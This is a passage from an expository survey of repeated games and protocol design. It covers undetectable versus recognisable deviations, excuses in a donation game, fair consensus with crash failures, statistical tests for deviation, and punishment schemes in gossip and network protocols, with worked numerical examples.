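which gives q ≈ 0.31. Every one-shot gain is then exactly zero at every history, so the profile is an equilibrium whatever the agents believe. Each gets 1.875, compared with 2 from permanent mutual help. If signals were wrong only 1% of the time, the same construction would give each agent about 1.99.

The drawback is that agents have no positive reason to follow the protocol, and q has to match the discount factor and the error rate exactly. If δ were 0.61 instead of 0.6, Ann would prefer to help after every signal, and at 0.59 she would prefer never to help. The gain from deviating is small, at most about 0.017 per round, so the profile remains an approximate equilibrium.

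Belief-free equilibria also limit what agents can achieve. Ely and colleagues characterise the set of payoffs these equilibria can support and find that it is often large. But in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, patient agents could sustain some payoffs with perfect monitoring that no belief-free equilibrium approaches, even as the noise in the signals vanishes.

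## Deviations that look like compliance and deviations that are recognised

Noisy signals hide what an agent did, but a deviation can also go unnoticed when everybody sees every action, because the others may not know why the agent acted as it did. If Ann doesn't help Bob and says that helping would have been too burdensome this time, Bob sees that she didn't help but cannot tell whether her excuse is true.

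Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, study both kinds of deviation among firms that collude on prices. In every round, each firm privately learns its production cost and sets a public price. The collusive agreement is a schedule that assigns a price to each cost level. In an *on-schedule* deviation, a firm charges the price meant for a different cost. Its rivals cannot detect this, because an honest firm with that other cost would charge the same price. In an *off-schedule* deviation, a firm charges a price that the schedule doesn't assign to any cost level, for example by undercutting the agreed price by a cent to win the whole market. Rivals who know the schedule recognise this deviation immediately.

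The same distinction applies to any protocol with private information. A deviation is on-schedule if an honest agent with different private information would have acted the same way after the same public history, and off-schedule otherwise.

The two kinds need separate constraints because only the response to an on-schedule deviation also affects honest agents. Honest agents never trigger the punishment for an off-schedule deviation, so it can be as harsh as credibility allows. The response to an on-schedule deviation also falls on honest agents whose private information calls for the same behaviour, so it must be severe enough to deter liars but mild enough for honest agents to accept.

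### Excuses in the donation game

Suppose that in every round, helping costs each agent 1 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. Each agent privately learns its own cost, and costs are independent across agents and rounds. Help is still worth 3 to the recipient, so the agents want help to occur only when it costs 1. An agent can help, withhold with an excuse (a claim that its cost is 5), or withhold without one.

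Let D be the fall in an agent's continuation payoff after an excuse. At δ = 0.9, two constraints keep excuses honest:

- If helping costs 1, a false excuse saves 0.1 × 1 and loses 0.9 × D, so D must be at least 0.11.
- If helping costs 5, a true excuse saves 0.1 × 5 and loses 0.9 × D, so D must be at most 0.56.

A simple rule gives a D in this range: if Ann makes an excuse, Bob owes her no help in the next round. She then loses help worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.24. She also loses the chance that Bob makes an excuse in that round, which would have freed her from helping in the round after. This raises D to about 0.26. If anybody withholds help that it owes without an excuse, both withhold forever. Ann's payoffs when both agents owe help are:

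| Ann's cost | Help | Withhold with an excuse | Withhold without an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.24 |

Ann does best by being honest at either cost. The protocol is an equilibrium for every δ above about 0.40.

From the start of play, the protocol with excuses gives each agent 1.36, compared with the 1.6 they would get if they could see each other's costs. The difference arises because keeping the agents honest sometimes requires Bob to withhold help that would have cost him only 1. The agents can avoid this loss by allowing no excuses and punishing any withholding permanently, but they then help at both costs and each gets only 3 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) = 1.2. If the high cost were 3.5 instead of 5, always helping would give each agent 1.5, while the protocol with excuses would still give 1.36.

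Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2004), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, find the same trade-off for firms that share all punishments equally. Prices that vary with cost direct sales to the cheapest producer, but keeping firms honest about their costs requires distorted prices or occasional price wars. In many settings the firms do best with a rigid price that ignores their costs. Rigidity removes the on-schedule constraints but tightens the off-schedule one, so the firms must be more patient. In the donation game with a high cost of 3.5, an agent will help at that cost only if δ is at least 0.7.

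Agents can also stay honest without waste if they can shift payoffs among themselves at no loss. In Athey and Bagwell's 2001 model, a high-cost firm gives up sales now and gets a larger expected market share later. If there are finitely many cost levels and firms are patient enough, they can earn as much as if costs were public. They do this by reallocating sales between firms with equal costs, which does not affect total profits. The donation game does not allow such lossless shifts, because efficient play already determines who helps in every round.

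Payments, which Athey and Bagwell also consider, would solve the problem. Suppose an excuse comes with a payment of 2 to the other agent. Ann would rather help at a cost of 1 than pay 2, but rather pay 2 than help at a cost of 5. Each agent then gets the full 1.6 on average. Neither comparison involves δ, so even impatient agents would make honest excuses. But they might refuse to pay, which is an off-schedule deviation. Permanent withholding deters it if 2(1 − δ) ≤ 1.6δ, so δ must be at least 0.56.

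### Costs that persist

These checks consider a single lie followed by honesty, which is enough because costs are independent over time. After a false excuse, Ann's future costs have the same distribution as those of an honest agent that made the same excuse. If honesty is optimal for the honest agent from then on, it is optimal for Ann too.

Suppose instead that Ann's cost stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. If an agent makes an excuse, a protocol might also release it from helping in the next round. If Ann's cost today is 5, she expects helping tomorrow to cost 4.6, but if it is 1, she expects 1.4. The release is therefore worth much more to an honest agent than to a liar. If costs were independent between rounds, it would be worth 1.8 to both.

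Fernandes and Phelan (2000), in *A recursive formulation for repeated agency with history dependence*, explain the difference by what agents know about each other. With independent shocks, everybody knows how an agent values each possible continuation. If shocks are linked over time, that value depends on private information from the past, so a single promised payoff no longer describes a continuation. The designer must also track what the continuation is worth to an agent that lied to get there. Fernandes and Phelan add a *threat-keeping* constraint that holds this second value at the level needed to deter the lie.

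Later lies may still not need a separate check. If the odds of each cost tomorrow depend only on today's cost, and costs can rise or fall, a liar whose cost is now 1 is in the same position as an honest agent whose cost has just fallen from 5 to 1, so the check for honest agents covers both.

With permanent costs, no honest agent is ever in the liar's position. Suppose each agent's cost never changes and an excuse comes with a payment of 0.5. An agent that helps after having made an excuse reveals that the excuse was false, and both then withhold forever. Let Ann and Bob both have a cost of 1, and let Bob comply. At δ = 0.9, Ann's payoffs are:

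| False excuses before Ann starts to help | Ann's payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.70 |
| 15 | 2.03 |
| She never helps | 2.5 |

Ann gains 0.5 in every round if she lies forever, but she loses heavily if she lies once and then returns to honesty, because her honesty exposes the lie. The one-shot principle still holds if the check covers Ann's situation after her first lie, where one more false excuse raises her payoff from 0.2 to 0.43. A designer who examines only agents that have been honest so far would miss this profitable deviation. To deter permanent lying, the payment must be at least 1, so that each false excuse costs at least as much as it saves.

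In *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks*, Athey and Bagwell (2008) return to colluding firms, now with costs that follow a Markov process, meaning the odds of the next cost depend only on the current one. If costs never change, firms are patient and the distribution of costs is log-concave (as many common distributions are), the best scheme for the firms is again a rigid price with equal market shares. If costs sometimes change, the best scheme directs some but not all sales to lower-cost firms. With two cost levels, Athey and Bagwell find that firms can match the collusive profits they would earn with public costs only if they are patient relative to how long costs persist. Chan and Zhang cite Escobar and Toikka's related result that patient players can approach efficient payoffs when their private information follows a Markov process.

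Persistence also changes how agents can punish off-schedule deviations. When costs persist, rivals' beliefs about the deviator's cost affect play after the current round, which they don't when costs are independent across rounds. Athey and Bagwell analyse severe "belief threat" punishments that exploit this in the supplement to their 2008 paper.

### Pretending not to have received a message

Agents can also lie about which messages they have received. In the consensus problem that Halpern and Vilaça study, n agents must agree on 0 or 1. Each agent likes agreement on its preferred value best, agreement on the other value second and no agreement least. Up to f agents may crash. When an agent crashes, its messages may reach only some of the others in that round, and it sends nothing afterwards. A protocol is *fair* if a value that c of the surviving agents prefer wins with probability at least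 c/n.

Halpern and Vilaça require that no agent gain by deviating under any failure pattern, even if it knew the pattern in advance. A failure pattern specifies which agents crash, when they crash, and which of their last messages get through. No fair protocol meets this requirement, even when at most one agent can crash.

Suppose Ann prefers 1 and everyone else prefers 0. If Ann does not crash, fairness requires a positive probability of choosing 1. If she crashes before sending anything, the others see what they would see if everybody preferred 0, so they must choose 0. Now let Ann send more and more messages before she crashes. At some point, one additional message, say to Bob, first makes the probability of choosing 1 positive. If Bob pretends that this message never arrived, the others see what they would have seen without it and choose 0, as Bob wants.

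Bob's lie is on-schedule, since an honest Bob who had not received the message would act the same way. The other agents cannot punish him by refusing to agree, because the protocol must produce agreement when the message really is missing.

Halpern and Vilaça therefore assume a probability distribution over failure patterns and preferences, and judge deviations by their average effect. Even then, a simple protocol fails. All agents broadcast their preferences and some random numbers in round 1, and forward what they receive until round f + 1. The sum of the random numbers then selects the agent whose preference wins. Suppose another agent crashes in round 1 after its message reaches only Ann. If Ann pretends to have crashed too, nobody else learns that agent's preference, and the probability that the sum selects Ann rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1).

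Ann's lie is risky because f other agents may really crash. The survivors would then count f + 1 crashes, which is impossible under the protocol, and abort without agreement. With ten agents, the lie raises her probability of selection by only 1/90 when it helps. But if f is large and crashes are rare, the case in which it helps is far more likely than f real crashes. Suppose that, compared with getting her own way, Ann loses ten times as much from no agreement as from agreement on the other value. She then gains on average from lying if the helpful case is more than 900 times as likely as f real crashes.

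Their final protocol makes lying less attractive and easier to detect:

- Only agents that still seem to be running in the first round without a new apparent crash can have their preference selected. An agent that feigns a crash usually gives up its own chance.
- Agents split their random numbers into shares and reveal them only in round f + 1. Nobody can predict the selection while it can still influence who takes part.
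- Messages carry random tags. To claim falsely that a message arrived, an agent has to guess a tag, which succeeds with probability at most 1/n.
- An agent that receives contradictory reports, or counts more than f crashes, aborts.

The protocol is a Nash equilibrium if f + 1 < n, agents care only about the agreement, and the distribution of failures meets two conditions. *Uniformity* requires that failure patterns be equally likely if they differ only in which agents play which role, so no agent can be known to crash more often than others. *Reachability* requires that information very probably reach another surviving agent without the potential deviator's help. If M agents are not known to have crashed, the probability that a relevant piece of information reaches no other survivor must be at most 1/(2M).

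The bound f + 1 < n leaves at least two survivors. They need two shares to reconstruct each random number, and at least one survivor other than the deviator must have chosen its numbers at random.

Reachability is just strong enough to deter a feigned crash. Suppose M = 10 agents seem to be running and four of them, including Ann, prefer 1. If Ann complies, 1 wins with probability 4/10. If she feigns a crash, there is at most a 1/10 chance that her silence hides an earlier crash and changes which round counts. At best, 1 is then certain to win. Otherwise the selection is among the nine other agents, three of whom prefer 1. The probability that 1 wins is therefore at most 1/10 + 9/10 × 3/9 = 4/10, so she cannot gain by feigning a crash.

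Forging a message is worse for an agent than complying. If she forges, she guesses the tag at most 1/n of the time, in which case she may get her way, and otherwise she causes an abort. If she complies, she gets her way at least 1/n of the time, and the agents still reach agreement the rest of the time.

A feigned crash raises the same difficulty as a permanent cost. An agent that has stopped sending messages cannot simply return to the protocol, because a new message would prove that it had not crashed. The proof therefore has to cover entire deceptive strategies. Halpern and Vilaça list nine types of deviation and start with strategies that only feign crashes. They remove these deviations one information set at a time and show that no removal makes the agent worse off. They then add lies about the agent's own preference, and finally the other types, which they remove starting with the earliest.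 The proof of the one-shot theorem undoes deviations in a similar way, but Halpern and Vilaça use a different order and compare failure patterns case by case.

The threat to abort is not yet credible, because an agent that thinks the others may miss the contradiction and still agree would rather stay quiet. Halpern and Vilaça extend the protocol to a sequential equilibrium by choosing beliefs about past mistakes. An agent that sees evidence of another agent's deviation believes that the deviator has already chosen to abort. Agreement is then impossible, so the agent loses nothing by aborting too. These beliefs are consistent because the mistakes that approximate the protocol include an abort far more often than not. But nothing else in the model supports them, and the threat would no longer be credible under more optimistic beliefs.

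An agent that has itself deviated knows whether it aborted, so this argument does not apply to it. The extended protocol instead prescribes the behaviour most likely to conceal the deviation, unless the agent knows that another agent has noticed. The protocol no longer prescribes honesty after a lie, so it can be optimal even at histories that are reached only by lying.

### Knowing who deviated

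An abort affects every agent, so the other agents do not need to know who lied. To punish only the offender, they must know who it is. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, require that the offender's identity become *common knowledge* among the others, meaning that they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on. Without common knowledge, some agents may begin a joint punishment while others continue as before.

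They ask whether an algorithm can decide if a game has finite-state strategies that always expose a lone deviator. No algorithm can do this for games where the state can remain hidden. They prove this by constructing a game in which two players learn at once that either X or Y has deviated, but can find out which one only by steering the game to a particular state. Exposing the culprit is then as hard as coordinating against an opponent with incomplete information, a problem known to be undecidable. If the players always know the state and only actions are hidden, an algorithm exists. This covers ordinary repeated games, which have only one state, even when each player receives private observations.

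### Testing for deviations over many rounds

A deviation that is undetectable in any single round may become visible in a long record. If honest agents make excuses in a fifth of all rounds, one excuse proves nothing, but fifty in a row are hard to believe. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) bases a protocol on this idea. In its model, agents agree to choose their actions at random with set probabilities, but they see only the resulting actions. They test statistically whether each agent's actions fit the agreed probabilities. If the test rejects, they switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game.

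Suppose Ann and Bob play the original donation game, where helping always costs 1, and agree to help with probability 0.8 in each round. Bob keeps a score for Ann, which starts at 1. After each round, he multiplies the score by his estimate of the probability of the action she took, divided by that action's agreed probability. To get the estimate, he adds 1 to the number of times she has taken that action before, then divides by the number of earlier rounds plus 2.

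If Ann complies, each factor is 1 on average, so the score has no tendency to rise. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that it *ever* reaches 40 is then at most 1/40. If both agents use this threshold, the probability that they ever punish by mistake is at most 5%, however long they play. If Ann withholds too often, the estimates come to fit her behaviour better than the agreed probabilities do, and the score grows:

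| Probability with which Ann withholds | Gain per round before punishment | Typical number of rounds until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 950 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 |

Capitaine and colleagues prove a general theorem, for payoffs between 0 and 1, that limits how much an agent can gain by deviating. An agent whose behaviour stays within a distance ε of the agreed probabilities gains at most ε. If an agent deviates by more, the test detects it within a finite expected time. When agents are patient enough relative to that time, none can gain more than ε + γ, where γ is the permitted probability of a false punishment, so the profile is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

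For this test, they prove detection in finite expected time only for *stationary* deviations, in which an agent uses the same wrong probabilities every round. Their bound on that time grows as 1/ε⁵ for small ε, so tight guarantees require extremely patient agents.

The theorem does not establish subgame perfection, because the test uses the whole record and a good record lets an agent cheat for longer before the test detects it. In the first rounds, Ann can withhold four times in a row before the score passes 40. After 1,000 rounds in which she withheld exactly 200 times, she can withhold 64 times in a row. At δ = 0.9, she gains from withholding if she can keep it up for more than ten rounds. More patient agents need a longer record to gain, but a long enough record always makes it possible. The gain from exploiting such a record can approach 0.8 when measured from the round she starts to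 cheat, though it is negligible when measured from the start of play.

No test can reliably detect deviations of every size. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) therefore tests for equilibrium against alternatives in which some agent could gain at least η per round by switching to another action. The paper's bound on the expected detection time grows roughly as 1/η². With two agents, two actions each and a 5% error rate, the bound is about 10,000 rounds for η = 0.1 and 1.3 million for η = 0.01. The test does not require knowing which equilibrium the agents are supposed to play. But it compares repeated play with an equilibrium of the stage game, so it would flag Ann and Bob for helping each other in every round, even if the Grim Strategy made that optimal.

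Capitaine and colleagues also give a second protocol, which divides play into blocks of fixed length and tests each block separately, so agents cannot exploit a good record from earlier blocks. This protocol withstands deviations of every kind, including those that change over time. It also achieves an approximate form of subgame perfection, which requires near-optimal behaviour only at histories that are likely when all agents comply.

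If every block is tested afresh, agents really randomise and the test is not too lenient, an honest agent will eventually fail by chance. Permanent punishment is therefore certain to begin at some point, and the blocks must be very long to postpone it. With two agents, two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1, the paper's formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds and requires a discount factor within six billionths of 1.

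## Message exchange in networks

In a network, the agent that detects a deviation often cannot punish it. An agent may deviate against a neighbour that it will not interact with again for a long time. The neighbour then has to warn other agents, but its only route to them may pass through the deviator. Whether a protocol passes the one-shot check therefore depends on which agents learn of a deviation and how soon.

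### Dropping neighbours in an epidemic protocol

In an *epidemic* protocol, messages spread through a network much as an infection would. Vilaça and Rodrigues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game*, treat such a protocol as a repeated game. In each stage, a source sends out a series of messages, and every node that receives a message forwards it to each of its neighbours with some probability. A node's payoff per message is

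u = (1 − q)(β − γp̄),

where q is the probability that the message never reaches the node, β is the benefit of receiving it, and γ is the cost of forwarding it to one neighbour. The sum of the node's forwarding probabilities, p̄, is the average number of copies it sends. A node forwards only what it already has, so forwarding does not help it receive anything in the same stage. In a single stage, it would do best to forward nothing.

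Under a *punishing strategy*, each link has a minimum forwarding probability, which can depend on the history. A node *defects* on a neighbour if it forwards with a probability below this minimum. After a defection, a specified set of nodes, including the victim, stops exchanging messages with the offender for the next T stages. With public monitoring, every node learns of every defection at the end of the stage.

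Since a node can choose any probability for each neighbour, it has infinitely many one-shot deviations. Vilaça and Rodrigues reduce them to a finite number. Exceeding the minimum only adds cost. Going below it triggers the same punishment however large the shortfall, so a node that defects on a neighbour does best to send it nothing. The profile is therefore subgame perfect if and only if no node gains, after any history, by dropping some set D of the neighbours it is supposed to serve:

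(u⁰ − v⁰) + δ(u¹ − v¹) + … + δᵀ(uᵀ − vᵀ) ≥ 0.

Here uʳ is the node's payoff r stages later if it complies, and vʳ is its payoff if it drops D once and then complies. The sum ends at T because the punishment is over by then. A node with five neighbours has 31 such sets to consider after each history.

### Punishment by the victim or by every neighbour

Vilaça and Rodrigues judge a protocol by the range of benefit-to-cost ratios β/γ for which it is an equilibrium among sufficiently patient nodes. No protocol is an equilibrium unless β/γ exceeds p̄, because otherwise forwarding costs a node at least as much as the messages are worth to it.

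If only the victim punishes, the ratio must be higher. Let p be the probability with which the node should forward to the victim, and let q′ be its probability of missing a message while the victim punishes it. A necessary condition is

β/γ > p̄ + p/(q′ − q) × (1 − q′ + (1 − q)/T).

If every neighbour punishes, an offender receives nothing for T stages, so a node that drops one neighbour does at least as well by dropping them all. Any ratio above p̄(1 + c/T) then suffices, where p̄ is now its highest value across all nodes and histories, and c bounds how much more reliable reception can be in one stage than in the next.

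The table applies these conditions to a node with five neighbours that always get every message from elsewhere. Each link has the same forwarding probability except during punishments, so c = 1.

| Forwarding probability | Share of messages the node receives | Minimum ratio for any protocol | Ratio needed if all neighbours punish for one stage | Ratio needed if only the victim punishes, permanently |
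|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 0.6 | 98.98% | 3 | 6 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 4 | 8 | 628 |
| 0.9 | 99.999% | 4.5 | 9 | about 10,000 |

At a forwarding probability of 0.8, a node that loses one of its five neighbours still receives 99.84% of messages, down from 99.97%. It would accept that loss to avoid serving the neighbour, unless each message was worth hundreds of times the forwarding cost. Redundant links protect a network against failures, but they also make each neighbour easier to do without. When all neighbours punish, redundancy no longer protects the offender, and if the punishment is also permanent, the required ratio of message value to forwarding cost falls to its minimum.

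### Why punishments should overlap

All neighbours can punish an offender only if they all hear about the offence. In the second half of the 2013 paper, monitoring is private, and a victim's accusation travels along the links of the network. The offender would block the accusation, so it has to travel by paths that avoid the offender. Each node hears it after a known delay, if at all. The equilibrium concept becomes sequential equilibrium with pre-consistent beliefs, under which a node assumes there have been no defections other than those it has evidence of. The condition on dropping neighbours is the same as before, except that it is averaged over these beliefs.

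Some networks cannot support any punishing strategy. In a tree or a directed cycle, for example, a victim may be able to reach the offender's suppliers only through the offender.

Even if news of a defection reaches every supplier, it may arrive at different times. Suppose a node has two suppliers, each of which delivers each message with probability 0.99, and the source sends 100 messages per stage. One supplier hears of the node's defection immediately and the other hears three stages later. If each punishes for two stages, the node always has at least one supplier and loses only about four messages. If the first supplier continues punishing until the second has finished, the node receives nothing for two stages and loses about 203 messages.

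Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore have all punishers stop at the same time, T stages after the last of them learns of the offence. They prove that in a network with redundant routes, if there is never a time when all the punishers are punishing at once, punishment can fail at every benefit-to-cost ratio as reliability approaches 100%. If the punishments all overlap for longer than the maximum delay, and reactions to the offence do not greatly improve the offender's reception in the meantime, the required ratio stays within a constant factor of the minimum.

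Delays also require nodes to be more patient. For permanent punishment, the paper's sufficient condition works out to δᵈ⁺¹ ≥ γp̄/β, where d is the longest delay. (The paper prints the exponent as d, but full punishment begins d + 1 stages after the offence.) If messages are worth twice what a node spends on forwarding them, δ must be at least 0.5 when news of an offence is immediate, 0.84 when it takes three stages and 0.93 when it takes nine.

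These results assume that nodes detect every defection correctly and pass on accusations faithfully, although a selfish node might prefer to save the effort.

### Settling each exchange immediately

A protocol can do without accusations by balancing each exchange. *BAR Gossip*, by Li, Clement and colleagues, does this in a system for streaming data between computers, some of which may be selfish and others malicious. According to Vilaça and Rodrigues, two partners must give each other equal amounts of data, and a node that has too little to offer sometimes has to send junk to make up the difference.

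Li and colleagues also make nodes choose their partners by a pseudo-random procedure that others can verify. If the choice were truly random, a node could pick the partner it preferred and claim to have drawn it at random. This deviation would be on-schedule, since an honest node might have drawn the same partner, but verification makes it off-schedule.

The analysis of BAR Gossip checks each step of the protocol and shows that a node cannot gain by deviating there. This is close to a one-shot check, and it rules out longer deviations if it also covers the steps a node can reach after deviating. Balanced exchange makes each step easier to check, because a node that withholds data loses something in the same exchange rather than many rounds later.

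Balanced exchange uses bandwidth for junk data and rules out some efficient protocols that need one-sided transfers. FlightPath, another streaming system, allows limited imbalances and needs no junk data, but its protocol is only an approximate Nash equilibrium, with a tolerance of 1/10.

### An equilibrium for every admissible network

In Vilaça and Rodrigues's 2016 model, the network can change from round to round. An *oblivious adversary* chooses the entire sequence of networks before play begins, so it cannot react to what agents do. Agents know the set 𝒢 of sequences that the adversary may choose from, but have no probabilities for them. In each round they see who their neighbours are and exchange messages with them. An agent gains β from the content of a neighbour's message, and loses 1 for each message it sends and α for each one it receives. It can defect by sending nothing, or punish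 a neighbour by sending junk.

Without probabilities, agents cannot average their payoffs over possible networks. Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore require the protocol to be optimal for each network sequence separately. A profile is a *𝒢-oblivious adversary perfect equilibrium* if there are consistent beliefs about past play such that, for every sequence G in 𝒢, no agent can gain under G from any deviation at any of its information sets. Agents do not know G, but complying would be optimal even if they did. Halpern and Vilaça found that no fair consensus protocol can meet a similar requirement for every failure pattern, but whether a message-exchange protocol can meet this one depends on 𝒢.

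The one-shot theorem carries over. A profile σ is an equilibrium in this sense if and only if there are consistent beliefs under which

Uᵢ(σ with a* at I | G, I) ≥ Uᵢ(σ with a at I | G, I)

for every G in 𝒢, every agent i, every information set I of that agent, every action a* that σ prescribes there and every alternative a. The published inequality has a* on both sides, which would make every protocol an equilibrium. The right side should contain a.

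The proof fixes one sequence G. The adversary does not react, so a deviation leaves G unchanged. With G fixed, the game is a repeated game with private information, and the usual argument of cutting off a long deviation and working backwards applies.

### Evasive strategies and timely punishments

Suppose Ann defects on Bob. In each later round, she works out what she might have seen if she had complied, and does what the protocol prescribes for that imaginary history. Vilaça and Rodrigues call this an *evasive strategy*. It is not a one-shot deviation, because after a one-shot deviation Ann would do what the protocol prescribes for the true history.

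Only Bob and the agents his news can reach without passing through Ann can know about the defection. A later meeting between Ann and one of them is a *punishment opportunity*. The set 𝒢 satisfies *timely punishments* if there is a number k such that, in every sequence in 𝒢, every meeting has a punishment opportunity fewer than k rounds later.

Without timely punishments, no protocol can make agents exchange messages at every meeting. For any k, there is a meeting after which Ann faces no punishment opportunity for k rounds. If she defects there and conceals it, she saves 1 immediately, and everyone she meets in the next k rounds acts with the same probabilities as if she had complied. After that she loses at most R per round, so her total loss is at most δᵏR/(1 − δ), which is less than 1 for large enough k. With R = 10 and δ = 0.95, a delay of 104 rounds is enough to make the deviation profitable.

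This proof needs the longer deviation. A protocol could, for example, require offenders to confess to the next agent they meet and accept a punishment. A one-shot defection might then be unprofitable, because Ann would return to the protocol and confess. The one-shot theorem still guarantees that some one-shot deviation is profitable, and in this protocol it is withholding the confession. The profitable one-shot deviation may be different in other protocols, but the evasive strategy is profitable in all of them, so the proof does not have to find the one-shot deviation for each.

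Vilaça and Rodrigues give file sharing as an example of a network without timely punishments. Users mostly trade with others who have similar interests. If a user cheats someone outside this group, the victim may be unable to warn the group in time.

### A protocol for valuable messages

If messages are valuable enough, timely punishments are also sufficient. In the first protocol of the 2016 paper, agents keep reports of all defections from the last k rounds and pass them on. When two agents meet, each imposes a penalty of π on the other for every recent round in which, according to its reports, the other defected. An agent can refuse the penalty, but then it does not receive the neighbour's content. The theorem assumes that β > 1 + α + kπ and π > n, where n is the number of agents.

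The proof checks one-shot deviations at every history. Ann saves at most 1 per neighbour by defecting, which is less than n in total. A report of the defection reaches somebody she meets within k rounds and lowers her payoff by at least δᵏπ. She cannot influence reports about herself, and defecting in one round does not change her punishment for any other round. She therefore cannot gain if δᵏπ ≥ n. If she refuses a punishment, she saves at most 1 + α + kπ but loses β, which is larger.

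With ten agents, k = 5 and π = 11, the first condition holds if δ is at least 0.981. But β must exceed 56 + α, even though sending a message costs only 1. Encryption can reduce this requirement. If agents exchange encrypted content first and release the keys last, an agent can save only the cost of sending a key at the end, and much smaller punishments are enough.

### Punishments that pile up

Vilaça and Rodrigues then ask what is possible if β is only known to exceed 1 + α and agents can punish only by withholding useful content. Since β may be barely above 1, a single punishment may reduce Ann's payoff by barely more than she saves by defecting once. Checking a one-shot deviation therefore shows that each defection must lead to at least one additional punishment on average.

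Papers on message exchange in networks mostly consider protocols in which agents always send something, even if it is only junk, because using silence as a punishment causes problems. An offender may not know whether the neighbour it is about to meet has heard about the offence and expects silence. It may then gain by behaving like a known offender towards one group of agents and like an innocent agent towards another. Silence can also block the only route by which accusations against a third agent could travel.

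Even when nobody stays silent, punishers may fail to coordinate. Suppose Ann defects on Bob in round 1, and Bob tells Carol in round 2. In round 3, Ann meets Bob, Carol or both, and nobody will have another chance to punish her in time. Bob and Carol can see only their own neighbours, so each has to punish Ann whenever they meet her, in case the other does not. If Ann meets both, she receives two punishments for one defection.

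This does no harm if it happens once, but if it keeps happening and Ann keeps defecting, her pending punishments grow without limit. The condition of *eventual distinguishability* requires such situations to stop after some round. It is necessary for any protocol that always sends something, has finitely many states and returns to full cooperation within a fixed time.

The proof combines both kinds of deviation. Ann's repeated defections are meant to reach a history at which she should expect more punishments than she has meetings left before the protocol must return to cooperation, and they do not have to benefit her. The requirement that each defection add enough punishments comes from one-shot deviations at the histories along the way.

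The second protocol avoids the problem under a stronger assumption about the network. In every round, the network must stay connected if any one agent is removed, and agents must know how many neighbours each of their neighbours has. News about Ann then reaches everyone else within n rounds. If she has x punishments pending and meets m agents, each punishes her with probability x/m, or with certainty if x is larger than m. In the example, Bob and Carol would each punish her with probability 1/2 if she met both.

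Checking one-shot deviations is again enough for the proof. If Ann defects on all m of her neighbours in a round, she gains m in that round. This adds m punishments on average, each of which lowers her payoff by at least β and takes place within n² rounds. She cannot gain overall if β × δ^(n²) ≥ 1. With ten agents and β = 1.5, δ must be at least 0.996. The protocol also needs a lot of communication, because the number of reports in each message grows in proportion to n³. It remains open how far this connectivity assumption can be weakened towards eventual distinguishability.

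### Spreading the name of a deviator

Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers a fixed network in which agents see only their neighbours' actions and can send free messages to groups of neighbours. The folk theorem for patient agents holds for every stage game whose payoffs vary independently enough if and only if the network is *2-connected*, meaning that removing any one agent leaves it connected. As with timely punishments, news of a deviation must be able to reach the other agents without passing through the deviator.

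Agents can punish an offender together only after all of them have learned its name. They also need protection against false accusations, because punishers later receive a bonus and an agent might accuse an innocent neighbour to earn it. Every message therefore contains a random number that serves as a key. If Bob spreads a false report, neighbours who know it is false circulate the key from his message. When a more distant agent receives the same key from another direction, it knows that one of Bob's neighbours disputes the report.

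An agent accepts a report if the same neighbour repeats it often enough within a block of rounds and no matching key arrives from elsewhere. If at most one agent lies in each round, nobody accepts a false report, and at least one more agent learns of a real offence in every block. In a ring of ten agents, the offender and its two neighbours know about the offence immediately. The other seven learn about it within seven blocks of 17 rounds, or 119 rounds.

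Benso then checks deviations phase by phase. Punishments and bonuses deter deviations in actions, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, and lies change nothing because nobody accepts them. The proof holds for any beliefs, as long as agents do not suspect simultaneous deviations without evidence. After simultaneous deviations, Benso prescribes short-sighted play but does not check it.

The proof also omits the case of an agent that offends again while news of its first offence is still spreading. The calculation for the intended path assumes that the agent would otherwise earn its usual payoff forever, which is false after a first offence. Each punishment begins a fixed number of rounds after the offence, so the punishments for offences in consecutive rounds overlap in all but one round at each end.

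Suppose an agent earns 1 per round, can gain 2 by deviating, and will earn 0.9 per round after a punishment that reduces its payoff to 0. A three-round punishment takes away about 2.7, which deters the first offence. But a second offence in the next round also gains 2 and adds only one round of punishment, a loss of about 0.9, so the protocol as described fails the one-shot check at this history. If punishments ran one after another, the agent would lose the full 2.7 for each offence, which would deter the second one too. Both protocols in the 2016 paper avoid the problem by adding punishment for every round in which an agent defects.

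## Assumptions about the player who deviates

Benso's proof and all the checks so far concern whether one agent gains by departing from the protocol. They all assume that the agent ranks plans the same way in every round, remembers what it has done, has no accomplices and can carry out any strategy, however much computation it needs. If one of these assumptions fails, a profile may pass every one-shot check even though a longer deviation is profitable.

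### Preferences that change over time

With ordinary discounting, an agent weighs round 6 against round 5 the same way in round 0 as in round 5. Many people instead give extra weight to the present. Economists model this *present bias* by giving current and future payoffs the weights 1, βδ, βδ², and so on, with β below 1. The weight on round 6 is then δ times the weight on round 5 when the agent is in round 0, but βδ times that weight once the agent reaches round 5.

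Take β = 1/2, δ = 1 and three dates. Ann can start a project at date 0, which costs her 1. If she has started, she can finish it at date 1 at a cost of 5 and receive 8 at date 2.

| Plan | Payoffs at dates 0, 1, 2 | Value at date 0 | Value at date 1 of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't start | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | |
| Start, then stop | −1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Start, then finish | −1, −5, 8 | 0.5 | −1 |

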